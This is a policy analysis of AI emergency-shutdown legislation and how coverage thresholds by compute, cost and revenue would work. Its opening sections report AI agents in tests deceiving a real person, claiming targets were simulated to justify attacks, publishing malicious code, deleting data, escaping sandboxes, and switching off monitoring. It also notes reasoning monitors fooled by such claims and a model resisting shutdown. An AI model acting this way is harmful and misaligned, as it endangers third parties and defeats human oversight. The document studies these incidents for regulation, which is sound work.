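AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its developer's safeguards against hacking, so the model had not escaped. This makes the exclusion in Lieu's bill more troubling than it was in OpenAI's case. If the exclusion ends only when a system leaves its test environment, it would arguably still have applied while Mythos 5 was deceiving a real person. If it ended once a system affected anyone outside the test, the bill would cover both incidents.

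AISI and Anthropic each investigated whether the model thought the people it targeted were real, and published their findings on 23 October. AISI recreated the situation in a simulation, gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. AISI then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

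*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. While working on the task, it often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The team found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

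Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the original record. The model began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may recognise a test more often.

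The incident has also made outside testing harder. Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations and kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Tightening security first is reasonable, but the UK government lost the chance to test a new model before release just after its predecessor had behaved badly. Because the arrangement was voluntary, the government could not require access.

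### Other attacks by agents

Anthropic has documented four more incidents involving its own models. It disclosed three on 30 July and found the fourth in August. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
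- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped when it realised they were real. In most replays it carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to find a way to abort its task.

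Anthropic at first described the three July cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that judgement in September. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real. It still carried on in replays that made this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. It has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

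Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught these incidents. They would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor accepted the claim too, a finding that should also worry OpenAI. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch it. A developer that relies on a model's written reasoning to decide when to pause needs a second source of evidence, such as a record of which outside computers the agent has contacted.

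These cases are the best documented, along with the Hugging Face intrusion and the UK test. The Indian Express reports that Meta, Google and Moonshot have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, but those incidents were not necessarily comparable in scale.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safety practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says OpenAI's models obtained non-public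 data from Australian government websites in June.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents did this during ordinary work, it would fit the AI Kill Switch Act's concealment trigger better than anything that happened in July, and the exclusion for testing would not apply.

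OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The incidents at Anthropic partly support that reply, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed warnings. No court has ruled on any part of the dispute.

The suit relies on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, so the court-ordered changes matter much more. They could resemble some of what the proposed laws would require, and a lawsuit may improve a company's habits. But a lawsuit is too slow to stop an agent. The state filed this one nearly four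 months after the disclosure.

### Were the models just doing as they were told?

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta rejecting "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He blames OpenAI's culture. Sceptics of emergency controls can similarly argue that companies told models to hack, removed the safeguards, set some tasks that may have been impossible, and failed to isolate the models. On this view, the remedy is a better test environment, and the incidents reveal little about the models that people use.

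There is good evidence that test conditions contributed to the incidents. Internet access was open by mistake in Anthropic's four cases and by choice in AISI's. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour and knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Anthropic found no case in which a model pursued a goal other than its assigned exercise. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction under production settings is further evidence that test conditions mattered.

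But "told to hack" does not describe what happened very well, because some agents went beyond their assignments. AISI asked Mythos 5 to find data in a simulated network, and in some runs it deceived a volunteer programmer, even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then went ahead, while others with the same kind of assignment declined.

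Some of the early incidents at OpenAI happened during ordinary office tasks, not hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent completing a spreadsheet tried to break into the shared service because it couldn't open some linked files. Another agent, asked to publish a post showing a particular time, gave itself full control of its computer to change the clock reading on the post. Both agents turned to hacking because the permitted route was blocked.

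Not all of the environments were weak. OpenAI's agents had to find and combine previously unknown flaws to get out, and they did so again after the company rebuilt the service. A stronger sandbox would have helped, but more capable models will test it too.

The sceptics are probably right that an ordinary customer's agent is very unlikely to do anything like this today, but they are wrong to think the law can ignore the tests as a special case. Developers run their newest models in training and testing first, often with the safeguards off. Every one of the well-documented attacks began there, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered any of them.

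## Which AI systems would be covered

A law that covers models during training and testing needs to identify them before anyone knows what they can do. Most of the laws and bills rely on how much computing went into a model, usually its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute doesn't measure danger directly, but a developer can calculate it before training starts.

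### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. Many recent models use only part of their network for each token, and for those models N includes only the weights in use.

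Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model whose original run used 9.6 × 10^25 operations would be 4% below the threshold. If the developer then added reinforcement learning worth another 10% of that compute, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

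In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised regulators to count only the computing used in pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, so leaving it out made little difference and saved companies from recalculating after every small change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training. The earlier advice no longer suits reinforcement learning, because a developer could stay under the threshold by shifting more of its training to a stage the law didn't count.

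### Where each law draws the line

| Law or bill | Line | What counts towards it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | All computing used to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic data | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Original training and the developer's later training | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Original training and the developer's later training | Commerce Department, upwards only |
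| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing worth over $100 million | Computing used to develop the system | Homeland Security, in either direction |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American ones, but crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A provider whose model passes 10^25 must notify the European Commission and can then argue that the model does not pose such a risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give developers no similar opportunity. The EU also counts the computing used to produce synthetic training data, which neither American text mentions. A model trained largely on another model's answers could therefore have a higher computing total under the EU's rules than under SB 53.

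American lawmakers took the 10^26 figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined it with a $100 million cost threshold, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. At the time, the figure was a guess about future models. No known model had exceeded it when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in February 2025.

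The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives may also not cover a model that is still partway through a very large training run, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The model's developer, however, qualifies as a frontier developer as soon as the run starts. Congress could close this gap by covering any model whose planned training would exceed the threshold.

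### What $100 million of computing buys

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets its threshold in dollars rather than computing operations. It covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States", as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security.

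To compare this with the other lines, one has to convert dollars into FLOP. Companies rent AI chips by the chip-hour. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and training uses 40% of that capacity. One chip-hour then yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations:

3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^18

At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At $1.50, it buys about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, exactly enough to pre-train the example model. As computing gets cheaper, it takes more compute to reach $100 million, so the law can stop covering a model of a given size even though the model is no safer.

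Computing gets cheaper over the long run. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. But chip rental prices rose in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, reports that an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October, $2.74 in completed rentals and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. The H200 performs about as many operations a second as the H100 but has more memory. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that it rented for $6.53.

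| Price per chip-hour | Basis | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Assumption | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | H100 in January, rounded up | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.50 | Assumption | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.74 | H100 in October, completed rentals | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $3.53 | H100 in October, advertised | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $6.53 | H200, completed rentals | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

At October's transaction price, the bill's threshold is therefore about half of 10^26 operations. The example model would fall under the AI Kill Switch Act even without its reinforcement learning, because pre-training alone would cost about $183 million. These conversions are rough. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost only $70 million, using a rental price they called optimistic.

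The bill does not say whose prices to use, and the choice between an H100 and an H200 can more than halve the threshold. The size of the order also matters. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* describes reports in December that rents were falling for small blocks of chips, while Elon Musk said they were rising for large, well-connected clusters. Developers train frontier models on large clusters, so an average of small rentals could misstate the prices they face. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily US prices for four Nvidia chips. Homeland Security could adopt these as a benchmark, but they cover publicly available cloud services, and some developers train on chips made by companies other than Nvidia.

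It is also unclear whether the price is the one at the time of training or the current one. For example, 45 million chip-hours would cost $90 million at January's price of about $2 per chip-hour, but $123 million at October's $2.74. If the current price counts, a chip shortage that raised prices could make an already trained model subject to the law. Using the price on the day training began would solve this.

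It is also unclear what counts as using computing to "develop" a system. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of their computing for experiments to find out which training methods work best. If those experiments count, many more systems will pass $100 million, and developers will have to decide how to divide the cost of one experiment among several models. If they don't count, the bill should say so.

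A fixed number of operations is a better test than cost for deciding whether a company must keep an off switch, because the company can calculate it years ahead and the result does not depend on the price of renting computing power. A cost test is easier for legislators to understand than a threshold of 10^26 operations, however, and it exempts models that are cheap to build.

### How many models would qualify

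Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that stops in mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. Only two models on the list have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

More models have surely crossed both thresholds since then. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the frontier moves from the EU threshold to the American one in about 17 months. Unless the thresholds are raised, neither will cover only a few models for long.

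Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (range 61 to 528). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

These forecasts leave out unannounced models, such as the research models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Epoch also counts a base model and all the versions trained from it as one model, so a regulator that counted every version separately would have a much longer list.

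Officials could manage thirty models, many of them from the same few companies, but couldn't closely study two hundred. A simple duty to keep an off switch might still be reasonable for all two hundred. Lawmakers could keep the number down by setting the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning found that such a threshold would cover a fairly steady 7, 15 or 22 models a year, depending on how far below the largest model it was set. But a model could then fall outside the law because a rival had built a bigger one. A model that can break into company networks keeps that ability when a better one appears, though defenders may have caught up by then.

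### How a regulator would find out

Developers know how much compute they use for training, so the easiest way to find out is to make them report it. The EU does this through its duty to notify. The FRONTIER Act would require larger developers to register with the Commerce Department every year, but they would have to disclose details such as the company's name, owners and contacts, not how much compute their models used. Adding that figure to the form would take almost no extra work.

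The AI Kill Switch Act does not require companies to tell Homeland Security that they have a covered system. The department could subpoena documents, but it would first have to suspect that a model was large enough to be covered. It might learn only after an incident that an unreleased model existed and that the company had no way to shut it down.

Outsiders can estimate training compute, but not very precisely. When a developer publishes too little to calculate it, Epoch infers it from the model's benchmark scores. In a check against models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25, which wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models on its list.

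That may be good enough for deciding whom to question, but not for imposing a fine. Cloud companies could provide better evidence. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for 58 days. A cloud company could hardly overlook a customer of that size, and it could confirm the chip-hours without seeing the customer's data or weights. Some developers, such as Google, own many of their chips, so inspectors would have to check the developers' own records.

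According to the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. It can only advise, so the legislature would still have to pass any change.

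### Why regulators start with compute

Heim and Koessler make the best case for using training compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also cheap to measure and harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because a developer using given methods can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold would also exclude most small companies and university researchers.

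They compare it to other rough filters in regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the ecological risk more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a smaller platform might also do harm.

They treat compute as a proxy for risk because it correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with the risk, though each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, but mostly not which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

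An emergency order is a high-stakes decision, and neither House bill would let officials issue one just because a model is large. But Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute if regulators can later remove any that prove unnecessary. A rough compute filter is therefore acceptable for the capability duty, which is much less burdensome than an emergency order, as long as the filter doesn't miss too many dangerous models.

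### What compute gets wrong

Critics think a compute threshold will miss many systems. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she raised relevant problems but misjudged the thresholds' purpose. Evidence from the last two years supports some of her criticisms more than others.

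**Better training methods** let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch's estimate based on benchmarks was 4.6 × 10^24, meaning it performed like a model trained with several times as much compute. Larger training runs also don't always produce markedly better models. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A compute threshold can therefore miss capable models that were trained efficiently, while covering others that used more compute for little gain.

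Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, but the FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Department only to raise it. The bill tells officials to account for advances in algorithms and to fit the threshold to models that present a catastrophic risk. If models at 5 × 10^25 became dangerous, officials could not follow that instruction unless Congress passed another law. Officials may also have good reason to raise a threshold, for instance if they learn that the models just above it are harmless, but if they can move it only one way, they will eventually be unable to correct a bad one.

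**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can give the new model much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own products, and rivals can use it to copy them. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, including o4-mini, probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. Codex-mini, which resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests, was built on o4-mini, so even the EU's presumption would probably not have covered it.

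A law could count the training compute of a distilled model's teacher towards the distilled model's total, or it could cover any distilled model that keeps a listed dangerous ability. The first rule is simpler but would cover many harmless small models. The second seems better, although it requires testing models for those abilities.

**Computing at inference** can improve a model's results without adding to its training compute. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the user can check each answer automatically. If the attempts are independent, 30 of them give a 96% chance of at least one success:

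1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

Agents also improve when they have more time, better tools or a store of notes. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one don't count computing used for inference. He describes four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below such a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power for each answer.

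This is the hardest of the four problems to fix by choosing a better number, because no one can know at the end of training how much computing future users will use. But it is less serious for emergency controls than it seems, because a developer that hosts a model can limit each customer's computing, and even the heaviest users still need access to the model. Ansari finds that major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, but that none of them would work adequately against a determined state running its own copy.

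**Small specialised models** were central to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that they could be "equally or even more dangerous" than the large models the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

A compute threshold does not catch specialized models. Epoch looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. A protein-design tool trained with a tiny fraction of that compute could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would exclude such a tool whatever its size, because they cover only general-purpose models. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

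But an emergency shutdown is a weak remedy for a specialised biology tool, which usually answers questions instead of acting by itself and can be run on ordinary hardware by anyone who has downloaded it. Controls on access to the tool and on companies that make DNA to order would probably do more good. Newsom's example supports other laws on biological risk more strongly than it counts against a compute threshold for emergency controls.

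Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model. He said it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A frontier model that books hair appointments would fall under the law, but the same weights may also be running an agent with access to a bank, and the developer needs to be able to stop both. How people use a model matters much more when officials decide whether to issue an order and how narrow to make it.

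A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so he could accept a crude threshold without contradicting himself. The legislature also acknowledges in the law that smaller developers' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and require another law.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The most direct alternative is to cover models that can do dangerous things. A law might apply to any model that completes a certain simulated network attack or gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. This would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large one that proves harmless. It would also account for differences in capability between models of similar size. For example, AISI's hardest cyber range distinguished GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol without considering their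 training compute.

A test covers only the abilities that someone thought to check, and it can miss even those if the testers give up too early or the model detects the test and behaves differently. Testing also requires a working model, so if the law applied only after a failed test, the developer could spend weeks running a dangerous model with no duty to be able to stop it.

Testing every model would also be a huge task. A test for hacking ability would cover tools that security companies use to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Requiring an off switch for these tools may be justified, since the companies can keep using them, but a law shouldn't treat an ability as proof of bad intent.

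Regulators would also have to agree on where to set the threshold, which the companies haven't done. All three leading American developers have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's refers to doubling the rate of progress, while Google DeepMind's refers to "substantially accelerating" it. The paper suggests a common minimum, met when a model makes progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. That would be clearer, but a regulator would have to wait three months to apply it, and the model might have helped build its successor by then.

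*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a broader test of performance, under which a model or system counts as frontier AI if its performance on a wide range of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This test would handle distillation and better training methods well, because it doesn't depend on how the developer achieved the result. It would also cover the leading open-weight models, which are only months behind by most measures. But it could miss a model that is mediocre at most tasks and excellent at hacking, and it would stop covering old models that still had dangerous abilities. A developer might also not know whether its model qualified until training ended.

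### Letting officials decide

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, provided it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, results on capability tests, the model's autonomy and its number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a large reach.

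Designation handles exceptions well because an official can consider several signs of danger together. It works badly for models the official has never heard of, including those a company uses only internally. An official can also designate a model because it is popular, although a fault in a widely used model does cause more harm. The main risk, as with emergency orders, is favouritism, which written reasons and a quick appeal would help reduce.

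The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials more freedom than that. It requires Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered systems and companies by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so the $100 million threshold might last only three months. The department must consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities, how companies deploy it and whether they release the weights. It may also consider anything else it finds relevant, and the bill sets no minimum or maximum for the new threshold.

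This flexibility is useful because the department could lower the threshold for efficient models, add a test for hacking, or cover small distilled models. But it could also extend the law to ordinary software. Rand Paul's warning about search engines and medical tools is more convincing if a secretary can rewrite the definition every year. Congress could keep most of the benefit by letting the department cover a cheaper system only after finding evidence that it has a listed dangerous ability.

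Yearly updates may also be too slow. In 2026, AI models took about eight months to go from first completing AISI's weakly defended test network to completing its hardened one. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the line only every two years, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. At the recent rate of growth, frontier training compute would increase 25-fold between reviews.

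### Combining the tests

How a law combines its tests matters as much as the tests themselves. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At October's H100 price, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, so the cost test would exclude no model that passed the compute test. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the cost test would begin to exclude some models above 10^26. A law that covered models passing *either* test would cover more of them, but companies would have to track two moving thresholds.

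A more useful combination would apply the tests at different times. With a fixed compute threshold, developers would know before training whether they must register the model and keep emergency controls ready. Tests during and after training would then determine which models needed stricter safeguards. Officials could add a smaller model, but only after publishing evidence of a dangerous ability, and could remove a large one that proved harmless. They would also need the power to raise or lower the compute threshold.

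This would still miss a small model with a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for, and it would place some duties on large models that never cause trouble. That burden is small if the only automatic duties are registration and a working off switch. Audits, long safety plans and licensing would make it large, so those should depend on the later tests.

The threshold for the automatic duties should be somewhat below the level at which officials expect serious danger. A developer planning the example model at 9.6 × 10^25 could not know exactly how much reinforcement learning it would need, and might cross 10^26 in the last weeks of training. If the threshold were 5 × 10^25, the developer would know from the start that it had to be able to stop the model.

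## Which companies would be covered

Most of these laws and bills set criteria for the company, usually its revenue, as well as for the AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose no duties on a company below its revenue threshold, however powerful the company's models. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover everyone who trains a large enough model, with additional duties for those whose revenue or spending is high enough.

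### Why laws look at the company

One purpose of limiting coverage is to spare small firms. According to the findings in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the aim is to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with 30 employees can't easily write a safety framework, pay an auditor and send regular risk summaries to the state.

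CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high compute threshold already largely protects small developers, because they can't afford such large training runs. A revenue test will protect more small firms if computing becomes much cheaper.

SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology to keep the "large" category aimed at "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a reasonable way to identify companies that can afford an audit, but those may not be the companies with the most dangerous models.

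The other purpose is to reach practices that span many models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives several examples. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to catch such problems. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI before the July intrusion was also a failure of the company rather than a property of a model, since the company was responsible for the shared service and for the decision to let the tests continue.

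### The three conditions in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company only if it does all of the following:

- operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one;
- makes that technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- earns, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

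The bill requires both $500 million in revenue and $100 million in computing, because the revenue has to come from a system that passes the computing test. Some reports on the bill have mistakenly treated either one as sufficient. The bill would not cover a company that earned $2 billion from a system costing $60 million to develop, or one that spent $3 billion on a system and earned $400 million from it.

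The definition does not require a company to have trained the system. The leading developers meet the conditions because they host their own models, and a company that hosts someone else's model could also meet them.

It is unclear whether the revenue condition applies to each covered system separately or to all of a company's covered systems combined. A company that earns $300 million from each of two covered systems would meet the threshold only if the two amounts were added together. Courts normally read the singular in a federal statute as including the plural, which favours adding them. Counting each system separately would also have the absurd result of exempting every new model until at least the following January, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year.

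It may also be hard to say how much revenue comes from a system. If a company adds a model to an office suite that customers were already paying for, the model's revenue might be the whole subscription, a small part of it or only the latest price rise. The department would need to write an accounting rule before it could enforce the threshold.

A corporate group might also avoid coverage by putting its unreleased models in a research subsidiary that serves nobody outside the group. Affiliates' revenue counts, but the company itself must operate the system and offer it to outsiders, so the subsidiary would arguably not qualify even if a sister company earned billions. Congress could prevent this by applying all three conditions to the group as a whole.

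### The exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use

A company is exempt if it operates a covered system, or makes one available, for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". This exemption seems to have little effect while the revenue threshold is $500 million, because hardly anyone earns that much from a system with no commercial use. It would matter more if Homeland Security lowered the threshold in one of its yearly updates, because the exemption limits what the department can do by rule, and a university using a system only for academic work would stay exempt even if the threshold fell to zero.

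The word "personal" is a mistake, though. A company with 50 million subscribers and billions of dollars in revenue could claim the exemption if it sold its chatbot only to individuals and its terms forbade business use. The government would reply that selling subscriptions is commercial, but the exemption concerns how people use the system, not whether they pay for it. Limiting the exemption to systems that earn no revenue would remove the problem and still protect researchers and hobbyists.

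### The state laws and the FRONTIER Act's tiers

| Law or bill | Company test, including affiliates | Period | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least $500 million in revenue from the covered technology | Previous calendar year | Whether the company has any duties |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than $500 million in gross revenue from any source | Previous calendar year | Whether a frontier developer has the heavier duties |
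| FRONTIER Act (bill), "large" | More than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit and registration |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), "very large" | More than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

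The three state laws use the same revenue figure. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both follow California's definition almost word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted Illinois law kept the figure. All three laws count the corporate group's revenue from every source, so a grocery retailer with revenue above the figure would become a "large" developer as soon as it started training one frontier model.

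In these states, a developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, depend on revenue.

New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A laboratory with no customers could have met that test. New York later switched to a revenue test, which made its law consistent with California's but removed the heavier duties for such a laboratory.

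The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no financial test. Anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who trains or starts to train a frontier model must report incidents within 72 hours, publish a report when they deploy a model, and obey emergency orders. Each higher tier adds to the duties of the tiers below it, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, so the largest companies have every duty in the bill.

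The bill's figures cover three years, while the states' are yearly. Fifty million dollars over three years is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the state threshold. Five billion dollars is about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times the state threshold. The spending test is the harder one to meet for the "large" tier, and it counts spending whether a company books it as a current expense or spreads it over several years.

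The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", while the state laws include companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". Under the Act's literal wording, a parent company that owned an AI laboratory through a holding company would be its affiliate, but a parent that owned it directly would not. The definition affects the revenue and spending totals, and who must obey an emergency order, since an order binds a developer's affiliates.

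### Regulating by company and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage mainly on the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

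They argue, in part, that models change too quickly for a law to keep up. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047. The companies at the frontier change much more slowly, and legislators without technical training can keep track of them.

A company test also avoids some difficult questions of definition. Under a compute threshold, a regulator must decide whether a failed training run counts, and whether a developer has made a new model or only adjusted an old one. If coverage depended on dangerous behaviour, developers would have a reason not to test for it. Under a company test, a developer can't avoid coverage by skipping those tests or by keeping a model just below a threshold.

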